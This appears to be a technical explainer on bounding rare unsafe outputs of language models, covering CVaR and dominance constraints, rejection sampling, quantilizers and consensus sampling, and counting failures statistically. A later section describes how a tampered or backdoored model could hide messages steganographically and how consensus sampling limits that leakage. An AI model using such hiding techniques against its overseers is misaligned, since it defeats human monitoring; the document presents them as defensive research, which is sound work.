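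Suppose 10% of model A's answers have a cost of 1, and 1% of model B's answers have a cost of 10. All their other answers have a cost of 0.

| Fraction averaged | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

The two models have the same mean cost, both over all answers and over the worst 10%. The averages over the worst answers differ only when α is below 10%, the share of model A's answers that carry a cost.

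Computing CVaR seems to require sorting all the answers, but Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids this:

CVaR = minimum over η of { η + E max( c(x) − η, 0 ) / α }.

Here η is a trial threshold. Raising it by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by the same amount times P(c > η)/α. The two changes cancel when a fraction α of answers have c > η. The tail then starts at η, and the second term is the average excess over η within the tail. For model B and the worst 5%, η = 0 gives 0.1/0.05 = 2, while η = 1 gives 1 + 0.09/0.05 = 2.8. The minimum is 2, as in the table.

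The formula also relates CVaR to moment constraints. CVaR is at most v if, for some η, the average of max(c(x) − η, 0) is at most α(v − η). Once η is fixed, this is a ceiling on the average of one feature, so the closest distribution to the base model is again an exponential tilt. Answers with cost below η have a feature value of zero, so they keep their relative probabilities. A ceiling on the mean cost would instead reweight answers along the whole scale, including harmless ones that differ slightly in cost. CVaR adds a search for the best η to the earlier method.

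### Lower costs at every rank

CVaR still reduces the costs to one number, whereas *first-order stochastic dominance* compares whole distributions. A model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's if, for every threshold t, they exceed t no more often than the reference's costs do. Equivalently, every percentile of its costs, such as the median or the 99th, is no higher than the reference's. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way. For example, if model A's costs exceed 0 more often than model B's, but model B's costs exceed 1 more often than model A's, neither model has stochastically smaller costs.

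Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average in Safe RLHF with a comparison of this kind. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses the model before reinforcement learning as the reference. It sorts the costs of answers from both models and compares them rank by rank. With three answers from each model, the calculation might look like this:

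| Rank | Reference cost | Trained cost | Improvement | Worsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Highest | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

RAD requires the average improvement to reach a set value κ, without subtracting the worsening. With κ at 1, the trained model in the table passes even though its worst answer has a higher cost than any of the reference's. The constraint therefore encourages dominance without enforcing it. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only when the worsening is zero, and report that it typically approaches zero towards the end of training. But their tables show improvement minus worsening, which equals the difference in average cost (here 1.33 − 0.33 = 3 − 2), so a positive value does not establish dominance.

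Training requires calculating how the improvement changes when the model changes. Matching costs by rank solves an *optimal transport* problem, which means finding the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving a trained cost up to a higher reference cost is the distance between them, and there is no penalty for moving it down. The exact solution can jump when costs shift slightly, so RAD adds an entropy term that spreads each match over several ranks. Sinkhorn iteration then finds the matches by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the required totals.

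The software uses this solution to compute how much the improvement would grow if the cost at each rank fell slightly. Each sampled answer receives its usual reward plus a bonus for every rank whose cost it does not exceed, and training makes answers with high totals more likely. Before the smoothing, a rank where the trained model is already worse than the reference adds nothing to the bonus, because slightly reducing the cost there leaves the improvement at zero. High-cost answers still receive fewer bonuses from the other ranks, but the constraint does not single out the part of the tail that has become worse.

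A developer can also rank outputs from best to worst and give some ranks more weight than others. Equal weights on all outputs give the mean, and equal weights on only the worst tenth give CVaR with α at 10%. Both are *spectral risk measures*, a family in which the weights never decrease as outputs get worse.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. RAD had to achieve an improvement of 10 and Safe RLHF an average cost of −10. These requirements were similar because the reference model's average cost was near zero. The researchers measured the share of safe answers with the cost model used in training. They also used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts absent from training, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of two answers was less harmful.

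| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench: beats Safe RLHF | HarmBench: loses to Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, weight on the worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

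With equal weights, RAD does about as well as Safe RLHF, as expected, since both then mainly reduce the average cost. Putting the weight on the worst tenth cuts unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. Consistent with its weighting, this version has a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost over its worst tenth. The reward model also rates its answers as less helpful, whereas the version with exponential weights is about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

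The HarmBench comparison matters more because its judge had no part in training. The worst-tenth version leads there by under four points, which is small given that its win rate and loss rate each varied by about seven points across three training runs. The exponential version has a clearer lead. Neither test measures unsafe answers that occur less often than a few times in a hundred.

### Training for a chosen level of risk

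*Risk-averse RLHF* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) puts CVaR in the objective instead of in a constraint. For each prompt, it samples several answers, ranks them by reward minus the KL penalty, and trains on the lowest-ranked fraction to raise their average score. Good answers outside that fraction therefore can't offset bad ones to the same prompt, but the method still averages the result over prompts.

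Risk-averse RLHF needs a separate training run for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so that an operator can choose the level of caution when using it. A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α, and training adjusts this network and the language model together using the variational formula. Five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers make its behaviour depend on α, and another small network computes how to mix them for a given α.

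They trained on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers and tested at the levels in between, drawing 64 answers per prompt. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a safety dataset. The score is the negative of a cost model's output, so higher is safer.

| Model | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Risk-averse, trained on worst 90% | 5.68 | 8.86 |
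| Risk-averse, trained on worst 10% | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Risk-averse, trained on the level tested | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Risk-conditioned, set to the level tested | 8.68 | 9.44 |

In these results, training on a narrow tail greatly improves the worst answers without worsening the broader average, and one adjustable model matches separate models trained for each level. A different judge, Gemma-4-31B, also rated the adjustable and separate models about equally in a test with the much smaller Pythia-70M. The setting did affect that model's behaviour, since raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the average score of the worst 20% from 8.55 to 6.12.

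There is reason to doubt the exact numbers, though. Liu and colleagues report 28 scores on this dataset for the untrained, prompted and fixed-level versions of Pythia-70M. Each is exactly 0.05 lower than the matching score for Pythia-2.8B, a model forty times as large. The matching scores for Llama are all between 0.11 and 0.13 higher than those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on such different models would be unlikely to produce such a constant gap, and the paper does not explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, its results are weak evidence for the size of any benefit.

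### Tail constraints on rare unsafe answers

All these tests used tails of 10% or more, far from one answer in a million. CVaR with a yes-or-no cost shows what happens when failures are much rarer than the tail. Let an unsafe answer cost 1 and a safe one 0, and let the unsafe rate p be no greater than α. The worst fraction α then contains every unsafe answer, plus enough safe ones to fill it up. Its average cost is

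CVaR = p / α.

A limit of v on CVaR is therefore the same as a limit of αv on the unsafe rate. To keep the rate at or below one in a million with α at 10%, the developer has to set the CVaR limit at 0.00001. The two constraints allow the same distributions, so they have the same target. An unsafe answer that the detector misses counts as 0 under both.

The argument extends to graded costs. If costs are never negative and at most a fraction α of answers have a nonzero cost, CVaR is the mean divided by α. The two cases from the discussion of severity, a harm of 1,000 once in a million answers and a harm of 1 once in a thousand, both have a mean of 0.001, so over the worst tenth of answers both have a CVaR of 0.01. Over the worst millionth, CVaR is 1,000 for the first and 1 for the second. CVaR can therefore distinguish a catastrophe from a minor failure, but only if α is smaller than the fraction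 of answers with minor failures.

If costs can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, safe answers can also offset unsafe ones inside the tail. Suppose 1% of answers cost 5 and the next worst 9% cost −5. The CVaR over the worst tenth is then −4, which satisfies a limit of zero. A limit of zero still guarantees that fewer than a fraction α of answers have a positive cost, because otherwise every cost in the tail would be positive. With α at one in a million, this would be the bound the developer wants.

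Training at that level needs examples from the worst millionth of answers. Liu and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt in training, of which about three belong to the worst tenth. To get three from the worst millionth, they would need about three million answers per prompt. Their bound on the mean squared error of the training updates grows as 1/α², so it increases ten-billion-fold when α falls from a tenth to a millionth. That bound is pessimistic. When the threshold is in the right place, the error grows roughly as 1/α, which is still a 100,000-fold increase. They also report that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α, and that energy applications typically use values between 0.1 and 0.01.

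Stochastic dominance doesn't require choosing a value of α. If the model's costs really are stochastically smaller than the reference's, and unsafe answers are those above some cost threshold, then the model produces unsafe answers no more often than the reference does. A limit on Rényi divergence would allow some increase, and a limit on KL divergence would often allow a large one.

But dominance only guarantees that the unsafe rate will not rise. The reference model satisfies dominance against itself, so the closest distribution that meets the requirement is the reference model unchanged. If it gives 1,000 unsafe answers in a billion, the trained model may give 1,000 as well. RAD also requires an improvement, but a model can meet that requirement by lowering costs on common answers alone. The comparison also pools costs from all prompts, so a model could still become more dangerous on a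 rare one. To check dominance at the highest ranks, the developer needs samples of rare answers, as with CVaR.

### Learning from near misses

The best argument for tail constraints is that they may reduce failures too rare to appear in training. For example, a model might advise pouring bleach on an acidic cleaner once in a million answers, but recommend bleach without mentioning ventilation once in a hundred. A yes-or-no detector that flags only the dangerous mixture would rarely flag anything during training, so it would provide almost no training signal. A graded cost assigns a moderate cost to the answer that omits ventilation, and a tail constraint concentrates training on that answer. Because the network uses the same parameters for both answers, making the careless one less likely may also make the dangerous one less likely.

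In the target distribution, every answer's probability depends on its own cost, whether or not anyone has sampled it. A network, however, learns only from the answers sampled during training. If training also made unsampled unsafe answers less likely, that would be useful, but it would result from how the network happens to generalise rather than from the constraint.

The HarmBench results give some indirect support. Versions of RAD with rising weights did better than Safe RLHF on adversarial prompts from outside the training data, which suggests, as Chittepu and colleagues say, that the benefit of concentrating on high costs carries over to new situations. However, the judge only chose the less harmful of two answers, so the test did not measure how often severe failures occurred. The evidence from Liu and colleagues has odd numbers and concerns tails that were sampled plentifully in training.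 Neither paper reports a direct test, which would train only on mild failures and then measure the rate of severe ones.

The defence also needs a cost model that ranks near misses correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model responds to keywords. In one example, a user asks how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the reply says to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. The paper promotes a competing method, so its examples may not be typical. But if a cost model does treat warnings as near misses, training on the tail will remove the warnings.

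The same paper traces part of the problem to learning from comparisons. When annotators compare two safe answers, they must mark one as more harmful, and training raises its cost. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. The paper's alternative is a classifier trained on the labels alone. This avoids the pressure from comparisons, but the labels don't record severity. The classifier's score reflects the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe, so a plainly illegal but trivial suggestion could score higher than a subtle and lethal one.

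## Capping or rejecting individual outputs

Developers apply limits on averages and tails during training, but a trained network can still produce any output by chance. Developers can also decide whether to release an answer after the model has written it.

### Drawing again until an answer passes

Rejection sampling is the simplest such method. The software draws an answer from the base model and runs the detector on it. If the detector flags the answer, the software discards it and draws another. Let A be the probability that a draw passes. A passing answer x can come out on the first attempt, with probability a(x), on the second, with probability (1 − A)a(x), and so on. The total is

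a(x) + (1 − A) a(x) + (1 − A)² a(x) + … = a(x) / A.

Rejection samples exactly from the base model conditioned on passing the detector, which is the target distribution for a complete ban. The flagged rate is zero and the KL divergence from the base model is −log A. This holds for each prompt separately, however rare the prompt is. The average number of draws per answer is 1/A, which is 1.01 for the drain question, where 99% of answers pass.

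Rejection can also produce a ceiling. The software would bring the drain answers from 1% unsafe to exactly 0.01% by releasing each flagged answer with probability 1/101, the factor exp(λ) from the earlier example. A developer might want this if most flagged answers were false alarms.

The probability of each unsafe answer that the detector misses also rises by a factor of 1/A. The increase is negligible when A is 99%, but serious on the very dangerous prompt from the discussion of complete bans, where the detector flags 94.05% of answers, misses another 4.95% that are unsafe, and correctly passes the 1% that are safe. The developer can reduce the damage by limiting the number of draws and refusing when they run out.

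| Draws allowed before refusing | Unsafe answers released | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95% | 94% |
| 3 | 14% | 83% |
| No limit | 83% | 0% |

If the system draws at most n answers, its rate of missed unsafe answers is at most n times the base model's. Repeated flags suggest that the prompt is dangerous, and a system that keeps drawing does not use that evidence. However, refusals move the output further from the base model, which would rarely have refused.

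### Why training cannot replace the filter

Rejection is slow when few draws pass, so it would be convenient to train a network that produces only passing answers. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that this is difficult because fine-tuning alone never removes an output completely. The last step of the network's calculation gives every token a positive probability.

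Blocking forbidden tokens during generation removes them but distorts the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model starts half its answers about clogged drains with "Use" and half with "Mix". After "Use" it always recommends a plunger. After "Mix" it recommends bleach and acid 90% of the time, and baking soda and vinegar 10% of the time. If "bleach" and "acid" are blocked, every "Mix" answer recommends baking soda and vinegar, so the model gives that advice as often as it recommends a plunger, rather than a tenth as often.

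| Answer | Base model | Exact target | Blocking "bleach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 50% | 91% | 50% |
| Mix baking soda and vinegar | 5% | 9% | 50% |
| Mix bleach and acid | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking makes baking soda ten times as common as in the base model, because the block takes effect only after the model has written "Mix", when baking soda is the only way left to finish. The exact target would make "Mix" a less likely first word.

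To get this right, a network has to compute at each word how likely the finished text is to pass. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient network can do this in every case. Their proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that for some problems, a solution is quick to check but no quick method can always determine whether one exists.

The argument uses a hypothetical base model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that quickly checks the solution. The target contains only puzzles with correct solutions, so it never begins with an unsolvable puzzle. If a network matched the target, anyone could quickly test whether any puzzle of this kind was solvable by checking whether the network gave it a probability above zero as an opening. This contradicts the conjecture.

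The theorem shows that for some combination of base model and filter, no efficient network can match the target exactly. It doesn't show that this is true of a filter for dangerous drain advice, and it doesn't limit how closely a network can approximate the target. The simpler fact about positive probabilities probably matters more for a deployed model.

### Training first, then rejecting

Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called GUARD. They train a network π to approximate the target p, then apply rejection to the network's outputs instead of the base model's. Every released output passes the filter, even if the training was poor. Better training makes sampling faster and brings the distribution of released outputs closer to p.

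The Pythagorean identity connects the two benefits. Let h be the distribution of released outputs and A the probability that a draw from π passes. Rejection makes h the closest distribution to π that always passes the filter, at a divergence of −log A. The target p always passes too, so

KL(p, π) = KL(p, h) − log A.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so KL(p, π) is an upper limit on each. Training that reduces KL(p, π) therefore lowers the limit on both the remaining error and −log A, which grows as more outputs are rejected.

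The researchers tested this with two constraints that the base models rarely satisfied. One required Gemma-2B to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". The other required a version of GPT-2 to continue a sad story opening and end with a sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positive emotion.

| Constraint | Base model draws that pass | Trained network draws that pass | Average draws per output, before and after |
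|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 and 2.4 |
| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 and 3.3 |

For "amazing", the divergence of the released texts from the target, KL(p, h), was 0.633 nats, compared with 6.06 nats for a crude sampler that inserted the word at the end if it had not yet appeared. Prompting the base model to use the word also raised the pass rate, but the texts were more repetitive and tended to use the word near the beginning. Training worked best when it started with such a prompt and continued with *distributional policy gradient*, which samples from the current network and moves it towards the target. Kim and colleagues credit this method to Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019).

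In both experiments, permitted outputs were rare. With safety constraints, nearly every output from the base model usually passes, so sampling from it and rejecting unsafe outputs takes little extra compute. GUARD would therefore help mainly on prompts where the base model is usually unsafe.

On those prompts, a developer should be careful with outputs that the filter misses. Rejection from the base model raises their probability by a known factor, 1/A. With GUARD, the factor applies to the trained network's probabilities, and that network may already produce these outputs more often than the base model does. If KL(p, h) is 0.633 nats, up to 47% of released texts could be ones that the target practically never produces, though nothing suggests that this happened in the experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can produce undesirable outputs when the filter is wrong.

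A finer acceptance rule can repair this. In *quasi-rejection sampling*, which Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) describe in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, the software accepts a passing draw from π with probability

min( 1, a(x) / (β π(x)) ).

The rule discards many copies of any output that the trained model produces much more often than the base model does. If training has raised the probability of an undetected dangerous output from one in a million to one in a thousand, then with β = 1 the rule accepts only one in a thousand copies of it. Raising β brings the accepted outputs closer to the target distribution but discards more samples.

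Eikema and colleagues show that the sampler's total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − c, where c is the share of the target's probability on outputs with a(x) ≤ βπ(x). With c at 99.9%, this allows any event's probability to change by 0.1 percentage points, which makes the bound useless for a one-in-a-million event. But their formulas imply a much tighter bound for unsafe outputs. The sampler gives each output a weight of at most a(x), and its weights add up to at least c times the target's total, so no output can be more than 1/c times as likely as in the target. With c at 99.9%, the probability of any set of unsafe outputs is at most about 0.1% higher than in the target, in relative terms.

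The extra accuracy requires more draws. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) measured how many more in an earlier version of *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, using a network they had deliberately left far from the target. Quasi-rejection needed 1.36 times as many draws as plain rejection to halve the divergence, and almost ten times as many to cut it to a tenth. An older method based on random walks needed ten and fifty times as many for the same two reductions. These figures come from a simplified estimate that considered only where "amazing" appeared in the text.

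### Quantilizers

Rejection bounds the increase in every output's probability, including outputs that no detector recognises. This is because the software releases x with probability at most a(x)/A, whatever rule it uses to accept or discard draws. A developer can therefore cap the density ratio by choosing A in advance.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2015, uses such a cap to limit the side effects of pursuing a score. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs that together make up a fraction q of the base model's probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the highest-scoring 1% of what the base model would produce, whereas an ordinary optimiser picks the single highest-scoring output.

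Each output in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and all others drop to zero. So for any unsafe set U,

p(U) = Σ a(x) / q, summed over outputs in both U and the top fraction,

and this is at most a(U)/q. An event with a base rate of one in a million can reach one in 10,000 when q is 0.01. At a billion answers a day, that is at most 100,000 instead of 1,000.

The proof does not depend on which outputs are in U, so the bound holds for every unsafe set, including those nobody has thought of. It also extends to severity: for any non-negative measure of harm c(x), the average under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the average under the base model. This remains true when harm has a heavy tail, in which case a KL budget does not limit average harm.

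Among all distributions that respect the same cap, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it gives the best outputs as much probability as the cap allows before giving any to the next best. Without further information, no distribution with the same maximum ratio has a better guarantee, since all the hidden harm might lie in an output whose probability rose by that ratio.

In practice, the software could draw 1,000 answers, keep the ten with the highest scores and release one of those at random. The bound holds exactly for this procedure. The 1,000 draws contain 1,000 × a(U) unsafe answers on average, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of release, so the probability of releasing an unsafe answer is at most 100 × a(U). Best-of-100 sampling is the special case with 100 draws and one answer kept.

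The guarantee depends on how often the base model is unsafe. If its unsafe rate is 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could be unsafe every time. To guarantee at most one unsafe answer in a billion with the same q, the developer needs a base rate of at most one in 100 billion, which is far too low to check by ordinary sampling. If a prompt makes the base model unsafe half the time, the guarantee offers no useful protection. Raising q strengthens the guarantee, but at q = 1 the quantilizer is the same as the base model.

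The score determines how much of the permitted increase occurs. If a reward model gives confident, detailed instructions high scores and the unsafe answers fit that description, most of them may be in the top 1%. A score unrelated to danger would leave the unsafe rate about the same. The quantilizer also discards 99% of the base model's output, which may include useful warnings that score badly.

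Repeated use weakens the cap. Suppose a model quantilizes each of ten turns in a conversation with q = 0.01, and some harm requires an unusual answer in every turn. Each answer can become up to 100 times more likely, so the whole sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times more likely. To keep the limit at 100 for the whole conversation, the developer would have to rank and select whole conversations.

### From copyright to consensus

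A quantilizer requires a base model that the developer trusts, but a developer with several models may believe that most are safe without knowing which. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak dealt with a milder form of this problem in 2023, when they looked for a provable limit on how often a generative model copies protected works.

Their definition, *near access-freeness*, compares the deployed model with a safe model that had no access to the work in question. Its strictest form caps the deployed model's probability of producing each output at 2^k times the safe model's probability, where k is a chosen number of bits. A model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. If the safe model's chance of doing so is 10⁻³⁰ and k is 20, the deployed model's chance is at most about 10⁻²⁴.

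To achieve this, the developer can train two models on separate halves of the data. If a work appears in only one half, one of the models was trained without it. The developer then samples each text in proportion to the smaller of its two probabilities. Let Z be the sum of these smaller probabilities over all texts, which measures how much the two models overlap. The sampler gives each text at most 1/Z times its probability under either model, so it satisfies the definition with k = log₂(1/Z). The developer doesn't need to know which model was trained on which work.

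*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends this idea to models that may be malicious. One concern is *steganography*, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or images. No practical detector can recognise some steganographic schemes from the output alone, so rejecting the outputs a detector flags cannot stop them. Comparing models' probabilities can still expose these schemes, because a model that hides a particular message gives its output a much higher probability than honest models do.

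### How consensus sampling works

The developer has k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models the developer is willing to assume are safe. The second, R, is the maximum number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Ask all k models for the probability of y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

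If no round releases an answer, the system abstains.

Suppose s is 2 and there are three models, A, B and C, and someone has tampered with C. Models A and B are safe on the drain question, apart from a 0.1% chance of recommending a dangerous mixture.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average of all three | Average of the two smallest | Chance of release if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 60% | 40% | 10% | 36.7% | 25% | 68% |
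| Use a drain snake | 39.9% | 59.9% | 10% | 36.6% | 24.95% | 68% |
| Mix bleach and acid | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If we picked a model at random and released its answer, that answer would recommend the mixture 26.7% of the time. One round of consensus sampling releases that recommendation 0.1% of the time, even though the software isn't told that C is the bad model.

The chance of drawing y in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of release cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which we write as m(y). Over R rounds, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most R × m(y).

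Now take any s of the models. For each answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no greater than the average over the chosen s. Adding up over an unsafe set U gives

P(released answer is in U) ≤ R × (average unsafe rate of the chosen s models).

Since this holds for any s models, it holds for the s safest. It also holds for every unsafe set U, so the developer does not have to define U.

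Each round releases an answer with probability Z, which is now the sum of m(y) over all answers. The rounds are independent, so the chance of abstaining after all R rounds is (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.5005.

| Rounds R | Abstains | Recommends the mixture | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.19% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1% |

The actual rate levels off at 0.2% because it cannot exceed 1/Z times the average for the safest models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can abstain less often without weakening its worst-case guarantee.

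A smaller s makes the guarantee stricter and abstention more common. If s equals k, the system never abstains and accepts every draw, including unsafe ones from a single bad model. If s is 1, one malicious model can force the system to abstain by giving normal answers a probability of zero. If B is also compromised and recommends the mixture 80% of the time, the safest two models have an average unsafe rate of 40%, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

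Consensus can do better than its guarantee when models fail in different ways. With s = 2 and three models, the system never releases an unsafe answer that only one model can produce, because two of the answer's three probabilities are zero. An attacker would therefore have to plant the same *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in at least two of the three models. Kalai and colleagues expect less benefit against jailbreaks, prompts that users design to get around safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

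The method also limits how much a malicious model can communicate. The model can at most choose which of R draws from the safe models to release, or abstain. This choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2.3 bits per answer when R = 4. The leakage can accumulate, so 29 answers could be enough to carry a 20-digit card number.

### Experiments and the problem of overlap

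Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. They used 30 prompts and three sources. Two sources generated ordinary images, while the third hid a fictitious card number in each image. The matching decoder recovered the number from all 150 images from the third source.

| Method | Abstained | Released an image with a hidden number |
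|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The theory is more reassuring than the count, because an honest source would almost never generate the exact image that carries the message.

The test was also easy in one respect, because both ordinary sources sampled from the same model and so overlapped completely. The third source always produced the same image. Z is therefore one half, and the predicted abstention rates for R = 1, 2 and 4 are 50%, 25% and 6%. The results are consistent with these predictions, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. The results of a second test, on random 64-bit strings, also matched the theory. The system suppressed long hidden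 messages more strongly than short ones, which honest sources often produce by chance.

If two safe models overlap by 20%, then Z is at least 0.1 in the three-model case, and 44 rounds bring abstention below 1%. But separately trained language models may overlap very little, and overlap can shrink quickly as answers get longer. Suppose two models differ only in a series of independent choices of style, where one picks the first option 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. They overlap by 80% for one choice, 4.4% for 100 choices, and about 0.005% for 400. Guaranteeing an answer most of the time would then take tens of thousands of rounds, which would permit a risk tens of thousands of times that of the safe models.

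In practice, choices of style are not independent. A model that has used one convention for half an answer will probably continue with it, even if it usually uses another, so overlap falls more slowly. But Kalai and colleagues report that Vyas and colleagues found low overlap even between models trained by the same method, and they call this a crucial limitation.

They suggest several ways to increase overlap. Short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, leave less room for harmless differences. For longer answers, several large models could each write a hint for the same small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. This would make the final distributions more alike, although a malicious hint might still influence the small model. None of the experiments tested these proposals on long text.

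### Choosing between the methods

The methods rely on different things being safe. The last column of the table assumes that every trusted model produces some unsafe answer once in a million draws and that no detector recognises it.

| Method | What the developer needs | Highest possible rate of that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection, with 99% of draws passing | A detector | 1.01 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | A base model with a very low unsafe rate | 100 in a million |
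| Consensus sampling, s = 2 of 3, R = 5 | Two safe models that overlap | 5 in a million |

Rejection has the lowest figure because it changes the base model least, but it relies on the base model being trustworthy. If someone has tampered with that model, the rate of unsafe outputs could be anything, and only consensus sampling limits it. A quantilizer makes sense when the developer wants much higher scores than the base model usually achieves and accepts more risk to get them.

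Rejection is the only one of the three that can use knowledge of what is unsafe, and the developer can add it to either of the others. In consensus sampling, the software would run the detector on each draw and count a flagged answer as a failed round. Flagged answers would never appear, and unsafe answers that the detector misses would still occur at most R times as often as in the safest s models. But the software would abstain more often, especially on prompts where most draws are unsafe.

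## How a claimed unsafe rate can be checked

The comparison of rejection, quantilizers and consensus sampling assumed that a trusted model gives some unsafe answer once in a million draws. A developer who relies on that rate has to measure it, and so does one who has trained a network towards a target with that rate, since the network may not have reached the target.

A tester can sample many answers to one prompt or one answer to each of many random prompts. The same counting statistics apply to both, but only the first method measures the unsafe rate on a particular prompt.

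### Counting failures

Suppose a tester draws n answers and finds none of them unsafe. If the unsafe rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million answers without a single failure, and one in a billion takes three billion. If the claim concerns individual prompts, each prompt needs its own three million.

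Even a model that meets the limit will often fail this test. If its true rate is one in two million, three million answers will be free of failures only 22% of the time. A model will pass 95% of the time only if its true rate is about one in 60 million or lower.

When failures do occur, the tester can use the *Clopper–Pearson interval* to estimate a range for the unsafe rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this 1934 method to harmful answers. Suppose x of the n answers are unsafe. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of x or more failures is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer failures is 2.5%.

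| Failures in a million answers | 95% interval for the rate, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

With no failures in n trials, the upper limit is 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error on each side. A tester who needs only the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side and use 3/n.

The interval assumes independent draws and a sample size fixed in advance, but nothing about how large the rate is. A tester who keeps sampling until the limit looks low enough no longer has 95% confidence. The sampling settings also have to match those in deployment. Nazeri and colleagues tested one model on one prompt and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0 (the temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens).

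All of this also assumes that somebody judges every answer correctly. Missed unsafe answers are a bigger problem than false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 answers, people can read the 300 or so that it flags out of three million, but they cannot reread the millions that it passes. If the detector catches a share s of unsafe answers and flags none of the n answers checked, the upper limit on the true unsafe rate is about 3/(sn). Catching only 20% of unsafe answers therefore raises the required sample from three million to 15 million. That share must hold for the unsafe answers of the model being tested, and it may be far lower after the model has been trained against the same detector.

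### A rate from real traffic

The GPT-5.4 figures that Williams and colleagues published show what a developer can achieve by counting unsafe outputs directly. Their graders found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 responses, or roughly 32 responses in a sample of about 700,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 3.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. The sample came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It excluded business customers, API developers and conversations with attached files, so the rate may not hold for them.

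The rate had been 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, so it rose more than fivefold. This increase appeared in random traffic but not on OpenAI's set of deliberately challenging prompts, where neither model produced any extremist content. Such prompts can still expose failures that random traffic rarely triggers.

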